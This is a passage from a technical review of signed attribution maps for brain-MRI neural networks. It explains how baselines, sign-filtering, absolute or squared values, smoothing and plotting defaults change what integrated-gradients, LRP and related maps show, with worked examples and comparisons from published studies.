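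For the hippocampal voxel, the calculation is (0.5 − 0.8) × (−2) = +0.6 with the healthy baseline and (0.5 − 0) × (−2) = −1.0 with the black one. The patient, network and gradient are the same in both cases, but the shrunken hippocampus counts as evidence for the disease in the first map and against it in the second. The voxel at the edge of the ventricle also changes sign.

Both maps are correct. If the constant is 3.5, the patient's score is 0.5, the average healthy brain's is −0.3 and a black volume's is 3.5. The black volume scores highest because three of the weights are negative, so the model scores an image without tissue as it would extreme shrinkage. Relative to the black baseline, the patient's remaining hippocampal tissue lowers the score. The map with the black baseline therefore shows the remaining tissue, and the map with the healthy baseline shows the loss.

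A researcher who already has maps with a black baseline can recover the information about loss by subtracting the average healthy brain's attributions from the patient's. Against black, the hippocampal attribution is (0.8 − 0) × (−2) = −1.6 for the average healthy brain and −1.0 for the patient. The difference, 0.6, equals the patient's attribution against the healthy baseline. This subtraction works at every voxel in a linear model, but in a real network only the totals across voxels have to match, because the three straight paths between black, healthy and patient pass through different images.

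The preserved cortical voxel has the largest weight, so it would be the strongest voxel in a gradient map. Its attribution against the healthy brain is only −0.3 because its intensity is close to normal. Against the black baseline, its attribution is −2.4, the largest in magnitude of all, although the disease has not affected it. Deleting the negative values would leave only the fourth voxel in the black-baseline map.

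### When the gradient changes sign along the path

In a real network, the gradient at the scan can have a different sign from the average gradient. Suppose the output depends on one voxel and is highest at a medium intensity:

F(x) = 4x(1 − x)

With a baseline of 0 and a scan intensity of 0.7, the output rises from 0 to 0.84. The gradient at intensity x is 4 − 8x, which is −1.6 at the scan but averages +1.2 along the path from the baseline. The attribution is 0.7 × 1.2 = +0.84, even though brightening the voxel further would lower the output. The table of signs therefore applies to the average gradient, which a raw gradient map of the same scan does not show.

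Moving the baseline changes the result again. At a baseline of 0.3, the output is 0.84, the same as at the input, so the attribution is zero. At a baseline of 0.5, the output is 1, so the attribution is −0.16.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, proved that the sign of the average gradient can depend on how far the averaging extends from the scan toward the baseline. If the average is positive at one distance and negative at another, it is exactly zero at some distance between them. They conclude that the sign of the average does not necessarily match the sign of the contribution, and they recommend squaring the gradients before averaging.

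Their proof is a good reason always to name the baseline when publishing a signed map, but a weaker reason to square the gradients. In the example above, each of the three signs correctly describes how the output differs between the scan and the particular baseline used. Squared gradients can't represent this difference, and they no longer add up to it.

When a score depends on more than one voxel, a negative attribution is a voxel's share of the total change in the score, and it doesn't guarantee that resetting that voxel alone to its baseline value would raise the score. For example, if the score is the product of two normalised intensities, with a baseline of (0, −1) and a scan of (1, 0.5), the score rises from 0 to 0.5. The gradient for the first voxel equals the intensity of the second, which averages −0.25 along the path, so the first voxel's attribution is 1 × (−0.25) = −0.25. The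 second voxel's attribution is 1.5 × 0.5 = +0.75. The first voxel's attribution is negative because the second voxel's intensity is below zero for two-thirds of the path, but resetting only the first voxel to its baseline value of 0 would lower the score from 0.5 to 0.

### Two classes and separate logits

For a classifier with two classes, the probabilities of Alzheimer's disease (p_A) and of being healthy (p_H) add up to 1 for every image. If a small change to a voxel raises one, it lowers the other by the same amount. This is true at every step of the path, so with the same baseline

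IGᵢ(p_A) = −IGᵢ(p_H)

The map for one class is exactly the negative of the map for the other. A value of −0.02 in the Alzheimer's map corresponds to +0.02 in the healthy map, so deleting the negative values from one map deletes the evidence for the other class. This also holds for networks with a single sigmoid output, where the probability of the second class is 1 minus the output.

The derivative of the softmax function leads to the same result. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give it for any number of classes. For two, it simplifies to

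∂p_A/∂xᵢ = p_A × p_H × (∂z_A/∂xᵢ − ∂z_H/∂xᵢ)

where z_A and z_H are the logits. Exchanging the two classes reverses the sign and changes nothing else. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) contains a similar formula for Grad-CAM, in which the map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the logit maps. With two classes, it also gives mirror images, as long as the researcher compares the maps before Grad-CAM's final step sets the negative values to zero.

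Separate logits have no such identity. A voxel might contribute +0.5 to the Alzheimer's logit and +0.8 to the healthy one, making it positive in both maps although on balance it favours "healthy" by 0.3. Lerma and Lucas show that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the logits' gradients but leaves all probabilities unchanged. Suppose a second network differs from the first only by such a function, which lowers this voxel's contribution to both logits by 1.0. The contributions are now −0.5 and −0.2, so the voxel is negative in both maps, yet the two networks make identical predictions for every scan. The sign in a single logit's map therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent networks training happens to produce.

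Lerma and Lucas recommend using probabilities for path methods such as IG, although probabilities flatten near 0 and 1. With two classes, the difference between the logits avoids both this flattening and the drawbacks of using a single logit. Reversing the order of subtraction reverses every sign in the map. They also suggest the logarithm of the probability, whose gradients for the two classes have opposite signs but different sizes. When p_A is 0.9, the gradient of log p_H is nine times as large as that of log p_A, so reversing the signs of one class's map does not produce the other's.

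With three classes, such as Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and healthy, a voxel's values in the three probability maps add up to zero. A value of −0.10 for Alzheimer's disease might come with +0.08 for healthy and +0.02 for mild impairment, or with +0.10 for mild impairment and 0 for healthy. A negative value therefore means only that the voxel shifts the prediction away from Alzheimer's disease, and the other two maps are needed to see which classes it shifts the prediction toward.

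### Predicted age and other quantities

Researchers often describe signed maps of regression models in terms that fit classification. *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* (Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce, 2026), for example, describes LRP as highlighting areas that support or oppose the model's output decision. If the model predicts an age of 70, it is unclear what opposing that would mean, since a voxel could push the prediction down towards 60 or up towards 80. The sign has a meaning only relative to some reference age.

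In *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025) set an explicit reference for their LRP maps by fixing the constant in the network's last layer at the mean age of their sample, about 57 years. Negative values in these maps are evidence for an age below the mean, and positive values for an age above it.

This convention can mislead in individual cases. For example, a 40-year-old may have a predicted age of 50. The clinically interesting fact is that the brain looks ten years too old. But the map explains the difference between 50 and the baseline's predicted age of 57, so its values should add up to about −7, and most of the brain may appear as evidence for youth. To explain the ten extra years with IG, the researcher needs a baseline with a predicted age of about 40, such as the average scan of healthy 40-year-olds. The map's values then add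 up to about +10.

Letzgus and colleagues showed this effect on photographs of faces. They trained a network to predict age and adapted it so that LRP could explain each prediction relative to 10, 40 or 80 years. For a 96-year-old, the map had positive values across the whole face when the reference was 10. When it was 80, mainly the area around the eyes remained positive, which was more informative about what made this person look older than 80. A baby's map was strongly negative relative to 80. A 50-year-old's map had hardly any strong values of either sign relative to 40, which they took to mean that nothing in the face was unusual for that age group. They advise choosing a reference close to the prediction, which also makes sense for brain age.

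Hofmann and colleagues also checked whether the signs ran in the expected direction across 1,855 people. In 42 of 68 cortical regions, a thinner cortex went with higher relevance, meaning more evidence for old age, with correlations as strong as −0.44. Larger fluid-filled spaces also went with higher relevance, and the correlation reached 0.69 for the right lateral ventricle. Both patterns are expected, because older people have thinner cortex and larger ventricles. But the values in older people's maps also have to add up to a higher age, so some correlation of this kind would appear even if the method spread the predicted age evenly over the brain. The result is therefore only modest evidence that the sign is correct at any particular place.

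### Signed maps of scan quality

Richie-Halford and colleagues published signed IG maps for their network that checks the quality of children's diffusion scans. They write that the values are "dimensionless quantities but their sign is meaningful". Blue marks evidence for passing the scan and red marks evidence for failing it. The face study used the opposite colours, with red for positive values. Because the network has one sigmoid output, a map of the probability of failing would look the same with the colours swapped.

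The network takes four images per child. One is a reference image without diffusion weighting, and the other three show how strongly water moves along the left–right, front–back and up–down axes. The baseline was black. Richie-Halford and colleagues show one example of each kind of outcome:

- In a good scan that the network passed, positive values covered the whole brain and followed the white-matter bundles that run along each image's axis.
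- In a bad scan that it failed, the strong values lay mainly in the reference image, which had bands caused by movement. The authors infer that the network disregards the three direction images when it finds such artefacts.
- In a bad scan that it passed, voxels outside the brain had values as strong as those in the major bundles. The network's confidence was low.
- In a good scan that it failed, it did not pick up the long left–right and front–back bundles. The authors speculate that it expected the two hemispheres to match and gave negative values to features that did not.

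These readings depend on the signs, because bundles and movement bands could both look simply important on a map of absolute values. They are still interpretations of only four scans. The figure also shows only the strongest values, so the direction images may have contributed more to the second decision than they appear to.

With a black baseline, dark voxels get almost no attribution, so a missing bundle that leaves the direction image nearly black shows up as a blank area rather than a red one. Completeness also means that if the network gives a black volume a probability of passing close to zero, the attributions for a clearly failing scan must add up to about zero. Blue voxels must then balance the red ones, so the map can't be red throughout.

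### Gradient signs around multiple sclerosis lesions

*Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on positive and negative values in saliency maps of brain scans, though for gradients rather than attributions. The researchers used 4,023 scans from 687 patients to train and test networks that outline white-matter lesions. For each brain, the networks take a FLAIR image, on which the lesions are usually bright, and an MPRAGE image, a kind of T1-weighted scan on which some lesions are darker than healthy white matter.

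A segmentation network has an output for every voxel, so producing a single map requires a rule for combining them. For each lesion, Spagnolo and colleagues computed the gradient of each output voxel inside the lesion with respect to every input voxel. At each input voxel, they kept the gradient with the largest absolute value, including its sign. They repeated this for 50 noisy copies of the scan, as in SmoothGrad, and averaged the results.

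On FLAIR, the gradients were positive inside the lesion and negative in the tissue around it. On MPRAGE, they were negative inside and positive around the border. The authors discarded all values between −0.1 and 0.1. For correctly detected lesions, the median of the remaining positive FLAIR gradients was 0.50140, and the median of the remaining negative MPRAGE gradients was −0.19584. They concluded that the network relied more on FLAIR, which matches clinical practice. They interpret a positive gradient as marking a voxel where higher intensity would suggest a lesion, and a negative gradient as marking one where lower intensity would.

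An attribution's sign depends on the baseline as well as the gradient, so the opposite signs do not mean that the MPRAGE image was evidence against the lesion. Suppose that IG were computed for the same network with healthy white matter as the baseline, and that the average gradients had these same signs, positive on FLAIR and negative on MPRAGE. The lesion is brighter than the baseline on FLAIR, so the positive gradient gives a positive attribution. A visible lesion is darker than the baseline on MPRAGE, so the negative gradient also gives a positive attribution. With a truly black baseline, the MPRAGE lesion would be brighter than the baseline, and the same negative gradient would give a negative attribution.

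The negative ring on FLAIR marks tissue that helped the network find the lesion, though it is also easy to misread as evidence against one. Spagnolo and colleagues tested this on 191 medium-sized lesions that one of their networks, a U-Net, had detected. They blanked everything except the lesion and then restored the surroundings step by step. The scores rose as the healthy tissue came back, and with 7 mm of it the network detected every lesion again. The tissue presumably helped because it was darker than the lesion. Some of the improvement may have come from the image looking more like a normal scan, since the network had not trained on isolated lesions in an empty volume.

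The size of the negative gradients was also informative. The table shows the medians of each volume's highest and lowest gradients on FLAIR.

| Volume | Highest gradient | Lowest gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lesion correctly detected | 1.997 | −0.639 |
| False alarm | 1.630 | −0.522 |
| Missed lesion | 1.202 | −0.359 |
| Random volume without a lesion | 0.465 | −0.245 |

Both columns rank the four groups in the same order, and every pair of groups differs significantly (p < 0.001). Spagnolo and colleagues suggest using such values to flag likely errors. But with about 800 to 3,000 volumes per group, even small differences become significant, so these tests alone can't establish how reliably a peak value would separate a real lesion from a false alarm in one patient.

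## Discarding negative values: where it is done and what it removes

Researchers can discard negative values at five points: during the backward pass through the network, in the gradient before IG multiplies it by the difference from the baseline, in each person's finished map, in the group average, or in the program that draws the figure. Discarding them at one point can erase regions that would remain if they were discarded at another. Anyone with a saved signed map can redraw a positive-only figure to include the negative values, but a method that discards them during the backward pass never computes the full map.

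### Inside the backward pass

According to Smilkov and colleagues, guided backpropagation deletes negative gradients at every ReLU to emphasise positive contributions to the output. However, deleting them can remove evidence for a disease as well as evidence against it.

Suppose a hippocampal voxel has an intensity of 0.8 in the average healthy brain and 0.5 in a patient. A hidden unit responds to healthy tissue with activity h = ReLU(x − 0.2), and the disease score contains the term −2h. The unit's activity falls from 0.6 to 0.3, which raises the score by 0.6, so IG with the healthy baseline gives the voxel +0.6. Guided backpropagation replaces the gradient that reaches the unit, −2, with zero because it is negative, so the voxel receives no attribution through this unit.

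Another network might detect the same loss with a unit that responds to shrinkage, ReLU(0.8 − x), and a weight of +2. Its score changes by the same amount between the two intensities, but guided backpropagation now gives the voxel −2. The map therefore depends on how the network encodes the loss. It can also contain negative values, because the first layer's weights may be negative. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) took the absolute values of these maps, which removes the sign a second time.

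LRP has a setting for negative contributions. Under its alpha-beta rule, unit j passes the following share of its relevance R back to input i:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α × z⁺ᵢⱼ / z⁺ⱼ − β × z⁻ᵢⱼ / z⁻ⱼ) × Rⱼ, with α = 1 + β

Here z⁺ᵢⱼ and z⁻ᵢⱼ are the positive and negative parts of input i's contribution to unit j, and z⁺ⱼ and z⁻ⱼ are the sums of those parts over all inputs. With β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions and is usually called the z+ rule. Suppose a unit receives +3 from one input and −2 from another, and has a relevance of 1 to pass back.

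| Rule | Input that contributed +3 | Input that contributed −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic rule (same as input × gradient) | +3 | −2 |
| β = 0 (z+) | +1 | 0 |
| β = 1 | +2 | −1 |
| β = 4 | +5 | −4 |

Every row adds up to 1, so the total can't be used to tell which rule produced a map or whether it ignored negative contributions. All of these settings are used in brain imaging. Siegel and colleagues tested variants with β = 0 and β = 1, and *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity* used β = 4 because it worked well in practice. That is a weak justification for a setting that changes the balance between the two inputs this much.

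### From the gradient or from the finished map

The table shows how two kinds of deletion change IG maps of the four-voxel example from the discussion of signs. In that example, a shrunken hippocampus and an enlarged ventricle raise a disease score.

| Voxel | Weight | Healthy baseline, full map | Negative attributions deleted | Negative gradients deleted first | Black baseline, full map | Either deletion |
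| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hippocampus | −2 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Edge of a ventricle | −1 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Preserved cortex | −3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Voxel brighter in patients | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Sum | | +0.8 | +1.1 | +0.1 | −3.0 | +0.6 |

With the healthy baseline, deleting negative attributions keeps both signs of atrophy but removes the preserved cortex. Deleting negative gradients before computing attributions removes the atrophy, because darker tissue raises this model's score, so the gradients there are negative. With the black baseline, both deletions remove the atrophy and leave only the voxel that got brighter.

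The two procedures can give different results because a voxel's attribution is the product of its difference from the baseline, d, and its average gradient, g. The first procedure computes max(0, d × g) and the second d × max(0, g). They agree whenever d is zero or positive, which is always true with a truly black baseline because no voxel can be darker than black. If a voxel is darker than the baseline, the first procedure keeps it only when its gradient is negative, and the second only when its gradient is positive. The attribution kept by the second is then negative, so deleting negative gradients does not guarantee a map without negative values.

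A researcher could also discard negative gradients at each step of the path, before averaging them. In the earlier example F(x) = 4x(1 − x), with a baseline of 0, an intensity of 0.7 and an attribution of 0.84, the gradient is positive up to 0.5 and negative afterwards. The average gradient is positive, so discarding negative values after averaging leaves the attribution at 0.84, but discarding them at each step raises it to 1.00. Readers therefore can't reproduce a map from the phrase "we kept positive gradients" alone, because it could describe either method.

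All of these deletions break completeness. Let P be the sum of the positive attributions and N the total size of the negative ones. The full map adds up to P − N, which equals the output on the scan minus the output on the baseline. A positive-only map adds up to P, which is too large by N, and a magnitude map adds up to P + N. With the healthy baseline, the positive-only map has a modest error, adding up to 1.1 instead of 0.8. With the black baseline, it adds up to +0.6, although the patient's score is 3.0 lower than the baseline's.

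Two people can have identical positive-only maps but very different scores. If P is 1.1 for both, but N is 0.3 for one and 1.5 for the other, the first person's score is 0.8 above the baseline's and the second person's is 0.4 below it. Publishing the discarded share, N / (P + N), with a positive-only map would be useful. This share is 21% for the healthy baseline in the table and 86% for the black one.

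Rescaling can hide the difference further. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) sets the negative values of Grad-CAM maps to zero, including maps of three-dimensional brain scans, and then scales each map so that its values add up to 1. The map of a person with hardly any positive evidence then has the same total as the map of a person with a great deal. The maps still show where the positive evidence lies, but they can't be used to compare how much of it people have.

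### Noise that averaging cannot remove

Attributions at a voxel vary from person to person, partly because brains differ and partly because gradients are noisy. Suppose a voxel has no consistent effect, and its attributions across people are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The signed average of n independent maps then has a standard deviation of σ/√n, which is 0.1σ for 100 people. If the researcher sets negative values to zero before averaging, they can no longer cancel the positive ones. As more people are added, the average converges to σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ, rather than zero. If the researcher averages absolute values instead, it converges to twice that, about 0.80σ.

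The next table gives the long-run averages for voxels with different true effects.

| True average effect | Signed map | Positive-only map | Magnitude map | Squared map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.0σ | −1.00σ | 0.08σ | 1.17σ | 2.00σ² |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40σ | 0.80σ | 1.00σ² |
| +0.5σ | +0.50σ | 0.70σ | 0.90σ | 1.25σ² |
| +1.0σ | +1.00σ | 1.08σ | 1.17σ | 2.00σ² |
| +2.0σ | +2.00σ | 2.01σ | 2.02σ | 5.00σ² |

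Strong effects are visible in every column. A weak but consistent effect of 0.5σ stands out clearly in a signed average over enough people, but in the magnitude map it is only 12% above pure noise. A noisier region with no effect can also outrank it. With twice the usual noise, such a region averages 0.80σ in the positive-only map, compared with 0.70σ for the region with the weak effect.

The noise in an IG map follows the anatomy, so this matters more than it would if the noise were equally strong everywhere. Suppose the average gradient is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every voxel, and the baseline is black. In the positive-only map, white matter with an intensity of 0.9 then averages 0.36, grey matter with 0.6 averages 0.24, and fluid with 0.1 averages 0.04. The group map looks like a T1-weighted scan even though the gradients contain no information. With a healthy-brain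 baseline, the noise is strongest where people differ most from the average, such as the edges of the ventricles and the folds of the cortex. Readers also expect to see ageing and disease in those places. Smilkov and colleagues point to the same mechanism in photographs, where multiplying by the image can add an edge to the map that is not in the gradients.

An experiment on handwritten digits demonstrates this. Earlier work had found that IG maps hardly changed when researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, which seemed to mean that the maps had little to do with the network. *A Note about* (2018), a reply to that work, attributes this result to the use of absolute values. In maps that kept their signs, the signs changed a great deal as the weights became random, the attributions no longer covered whole strokes of the digit, and their sum approached zero. The reply recommends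 showing positive and negative values on separate channels. Its evidence on the signs is visual and comes from a few digits, but it fits the arithmetic above. The difference from the baseline determines where a magnitude map can be bright, and much of the network's contribution is in the signs.

Averaging the maps before removing the signs avoids most of the problem. Maddox and colleagues divided each signed map by the sum of its absolute values, so that every pair of scans counted equally, then averaged the maps and took the absolute value of the average. For 100 independent maps, this order lowers the noise level from 0.80σ to 0.08σ. The final map shows strong contributions at the frontal and temporal poles and in the brainstem, for instance, but still not whether changes there lengthened or shortened the predicted interval between scans. Maddox and colleagues write that they analysed "positive-attribution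 clusters". Every cluster in an absolute map is positive, so it is unclear from this phrase whether they went back to the signed average.

Averaging first can hide real effects that differ in direction between patients. If a voxel has an attribution of +0.4 in half the patients and −0.4 in the other half, its signed average is zero, even though its average magnitude is 0.4 and the network may use it heavily in every patient. A map of the standard deviation across patients, printed beside the signed average, would show such voxels.

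Researchers sometimes subtract the average map of a control group to remove noise. *Explainable concept mappings of MRI* (2024) does this with z+ maps of people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls. The subtraction removes the noise only if it is equally strong in both groups, which is doubtful when one group's anatomy varies more. The resulting map again has positive and negative values, but they now represent differences between the groups. In the paper's figure, blue marks regions with more attribution in patients and red marks regions with more in controls, so neither colour shows whether a region raised or lowered a score.

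### Absolute values and squares

Taking absolute values or squares keeps negative evidence in the map but makes it indistinguishable from positive evidence. This loss of direction affects even inputs as simple as age. *MAC-Net* (2026) predicts three measures of intelligence from fMRI and a few additional variables, and age had the largest attribution among those variables for all three measures. Because the attributions are absolute values, they don't show whether being older raised or lowered the prediction. The paper notes that they do not show direction or causal effect.

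Within a single map, squaring the attributions ranks voxels in the same order as taking their absolute values, so a threshold that keeps the top 1% selects the same voxels either way. But squaring increases the contrast between voxels. In the four-voxel example with the black baseline, the preserved cortex accounts for 57% of the total magnitude but 80% of the total of the squares. For a brain-age model, squared attributions are also in years², so they no longer divide up a predicted age.

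Magnitudes and squares can rank voxels differently when averaged over patients. Suppose one voxel has an attribution of 0.3 in all of ten patients, and another has 1.0 in one patient and 0 in the other nine. The average magnitudes are 0.30 and 0.10, but the average squares are 0.09 and 0.10, so squaring ranks the second voxel higher. Squaring gives more weight to occasional large values than to steady contributions, which is useful for finding lesions that differ between patients but risky when the large values are noise.

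*Rhamba* (2026) squares each person's IG map of resting-state fMRI, smooths it, averages it over time, people and five training runs, and keeps the top percentile. The stated reason for squaring is that it emphasises large contributions and reduces the effect of noise. This holds within one map, where small values shrink relative to large ones. But squared noise doesn't cancel in the average. Zero-mean noise with variance σ² averages to σ² at every voxel, so regions with noisy attributions can reach the top percentile without any consistent effect.

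Combining squaring with SmoothGrad causes a similar problem. *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies*, a study of Parkinson's disease, computes IG maps against a black volume for five noisy copies of each scan and averages the squared attributions. The copies are meant to let random fluctuations cancel. If a voxel's attributions in the five copies are +1, −1, +1, −1 and 0, their average is 0, but the average of their squares is 0.8. The average square equals the squared average plus the variance, so fluctuation raises a voxel's value. The study gives completeness as a reason for choosing IG, but the squared maps no longer have it.

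### In the display

Plotting software may remove signs without changing the stored map. Captum can plot all values, only positive values, only negative values or absolute values. It sets the top of the colour scale from the values that remain after applying the chosen option, so the same voxel can change brightness. In the four-voxel map with the black baseline, the voxel with +0.6 has a quarter of full intensity when the figure includes all values, because the preserved cortex sets the scale at 2.4. In the positive-only figure it has full intensity, and a reader who sees only that figure would think it was the most important voxel in the map.

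Some software discards negative values by default. One tool in TruLens' *Visualization Methods* defaults to positive_only=True, along with a blur and a threshold. A published figure may therefore lack negative values even if none of its authors decided to remove them.

A map that keeps its negative values can still mislead if its colours are not centred on zero. The default colours in Zennit's *Visualizing Results* run from blue through white to red. If the user scales them from the lowest value to the highest, white falls on the midpoint of the range, which need not be zero. The black-baseline map ranges from −2.4 to +0.6, so its midpoint is −0.9, and the edge of the ventricle appears pale red even though its attribution is negative (−0.2). Zennit's symmetric option avoids this by putting white at zero.

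A common reason for dropping negative values is to reduce clutter, but a figure can show few voxels and still include both signs. *Investigation of Deep-Learning-Driven Identification of Multiple Sclerosis Patients Based on Susceptibility-Weighted Images* shows only the highest and lowest percentile of each DeepLift map, in red and blue. The voxels shown lie mainly on and beside veins, in both patients and healthy people. This pattern is easy to see, and the figure still separates evidence for the class from evidence against it.

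### When a positive-only map makes sense

A positive-only map with a suitable baseline is enough for finding what raised a prediction, as long as the reader doesn't mistake it for an explanation of the whole prediction. If a patient's predicted age is ten years too high, for example, a researcher may want to know only which regions raised it. Similarly, a doctor may want to know which regions raised a classifier's score for Alzheimer's disease in a particular patient.

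Böhle and colleagues give another argument for leaving out negative contributions in LRP. A region that the network treats as healthy can lower the Alzheimer's score. Units in deeper layers cover larger parts of the brain, so a small diseased structure shares its units with the healthy tissue around it. Rules that count negative contributions then lower the relevance of the diseased structure too. Because early Alzheimer's disease can be very localised, Böhle and colleagues consider maps made without negative contributions (β = 0) more meaningful for clinicians. This argument depends on how LRP mixes neighbouring contributions, so it doesn't carry over to a finished IG map, where deleting a negative voxel leaves its positive neighbours unchanged.

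The reasons for taking absolute values are different. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute gradients clearer on photographs, possibly because the sign there depends on context. For example, a ball gives negative gradients if it is dark on a bright background and positive gradients if it is white on a dark one, although it is equally important in both. They considered the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Brain scans seem closer to the digits. Fluid is always dark on a T1-weighted scan, so an enlarged ventricle changes the intensities in the same direction in every patient. Siegel and colleagues used absolute values in their main tests for another reason. They scored maps by whether they fell in the correct region, and a mask of that region shows where the information is but not its direction.

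Magnitudes are also the safer choice if a method finds the right places but gets the signs wrong. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built networks by hand to count coloured pixels, so they knew which pixels raised and which lowered each output. DeepSHAP, a method related to DeepLift, located the relevant pixels well when they ignored the signs, but it failed their test for positive and negative pixels separately, often giving opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. Keeping only the positive values from such a method would delete many of the correct pixels more or less at random. IG failed their test when the baseline was slightly darker than the true background and passed with the correct baseline, so its errors depended on a choice that the researcher can examine.

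The main argument against positive-only maps is that they show "evidence against" and "no evidence" as the same blank area. *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* gives an example using LRP. In four patients whom the network confidently and correctly classified as having multiple sclerosis, values were high and positive around the rear horns of the ventricles but negative around the front horns, even at some lesions. Lesions away from the ventricles often had negative values or none. It is surprising for a lesion to count against multiple sclerosis, and this may reveal a flaw in the network or the attribution method, or an interaction with other regions. A positive-only map would leave such lesions blank, giving readers no reason to investigate.

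A positive-only map also doesn't show where the signal is high. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022) explains that in fMRI, a network can identify a mental state from regions that are less active than usual as well as from regions that are more active. Both can have high attributions. Readers used to ordinary activation maps may easily assume that a bright spot means increased activity.

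### Comparisons on photographs and brain scans

Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, compared signed and absolute gradient maps on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. From each gradient they made a positive map, ReLU(g), and a negative map, ReLU(−g), taking the largest value over the three colour channels. They replaced pixels from most to least important, using black for the positive map and white for the negative map, and recorded how often the network kept its original prediction. The numbers are areas under the resulting curves, and a lower number means the predictions changed sooner.

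| Photographs and network | Black, absolute map | Black, positive map | White, absolute map | White, negative map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Imagenette, small network | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Imagenette, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
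| Imagenette, pretrained ConvNeXt | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The signed maps did better in all twelve comparisons, and the negative maps, when the replacement was white, did about as well as the positive ones. The sign shows which way to change a pixel, but the absolute map mixes pixels whose darkening hurts the prediction with pixels whose darkening helps it. The result therefore supports splitting a map into two halves and keeping both, rather than keeping only the positive half. The test also favours the signed maps by design, since each replacement colour matches the sign. Llorente and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which kept a pixel only if its gradient for the predicted class was the highest, or the lowest, of all the classes. This brought little benefit, and the simpler maps often did better.

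Few studies directly compare brain-scan maps with and without negative values, and neither of the two that bear on the question used IG. Böhle and colleagues trained a network on 797 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls, and it classified 88% of the separate test scans correctly. They then computed LRP maps with five values of β. The maps looked broadly similar but became sparser as β increased. The ten most important regions overlapped well across β values when ranked by total relevance, but less well when ranked by the ratio of relevance in patients to relevance in controls.

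Böhle and colleagues also checked whether patients with a smaller hippocampus had more relevance there. The correlation between volume and relevance was −0.560 with β = 0, −0.562 with 0.25, −0.525 with 0.5, −0.457 with 0.75 and −0.361 with 1. They take this trend as support for leaving out negative contributions, but the support is weak because the first two values are practically equal and the test covers only one region, which was already expected to matter. A map that follows a known marker more closely is more biologically plausible, but it doesn't necessarily describe the network better.

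The other comparison comes from Siegel and colleagues' experiment on brain age in multiple sclerosis. They trained networks to predict age from FLAIR scans, then computed maps for 142 patients and for controls matched on age, sex, education, income, neighbourhood deprivation and genetic background. To find out what made patients look older, they kept only the positive values. They smoothed each map with an 8 mm FWHM kernel, scaled it to its 99th percentile and tested at every voxel whether patients' and controls' maps differed, adjusting for age and sex.

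LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation gave the areas around the enlarged ventricles more weight in patients than in controls, while SmoothGrad, DeepLift and input × gradient gave them less. The first result suggests that the network mistakes the enlarged ventricles for ageing, and the second suggests that it has learned to discount them. The methods divide the same way in how they treat negative values. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and some variants of LRP delete them during the computation, while SmoothGrad, DeepLift and input × gradient do not. Excitation Backprop, which amounts to the z+ rule in every layer, also highlighted the ventricles.

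That pattern makes the deletion a plausible but unproven cause of the disagreement. Siegel and colleagues list the loss of inhibitory effects as one of three possible reasons for LRP's errors. The other two, a bias toward high-contrast edges and the influence of extreme intensities after normalisation, would also affect the ventricles. The researchers did not test the three reasons separately.

Repeating the experiment with absolute values gave comparable patterns. This is the closest thing to a direct test of positive-only against magnitude maps on brain scans, but the paper mentions it only in passing and gives no numbers. It does help with one worry about the SmoothGrad result. Fluid is dark on FLAIR, so if darker voxels raise the predicted age, the gradients around an enlarged ventricle are negative, and the positive-only filter would delete this evidence. Absolute values would have kept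 it, and the ventricles apparently still had less weight in patients.

The similarity between the positive-only and absolute maps does not show that negative values can be safely discarded. Grad-CAM produces no negative values, so its two maps are identical. For the other methods, if the values at a voxel are spread evenly around zero, the average magnitude is twice the average positive part, and scaling each map to its 99th percentile removes most of that difference. The two maps would then agree even if the signs were random. Only a comparison with the signed maps could show what was lost, and Siegel and colleagues do not report one.

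## Smoothing, rescaling, thresholding and averaging

Smoothing and averaging are weighted sums, so positive and negative values can cancel out. Sign filtering, squaring and thresholding treat values differently depending on their sign or size, so applying them first can change how much cancels. Two studies that use the same operations and settings can therefore get different maps if they apply the operations in a different order.

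### Smoothing

Smoothing replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours':

Sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Aⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2s²)

Here A is the attribution map, dᵢⱼ is the distance between voxels i and j, and s is the kernel's standard deviation, which equals FWHM / 2.355. The weights add up to 1, so smoothing redistributes attribution without changing the total. A smoothed signed map therefore keeps its completeness, except for any attribution that spreads past the edge of the volume or outside a brain mask applied afterwards.

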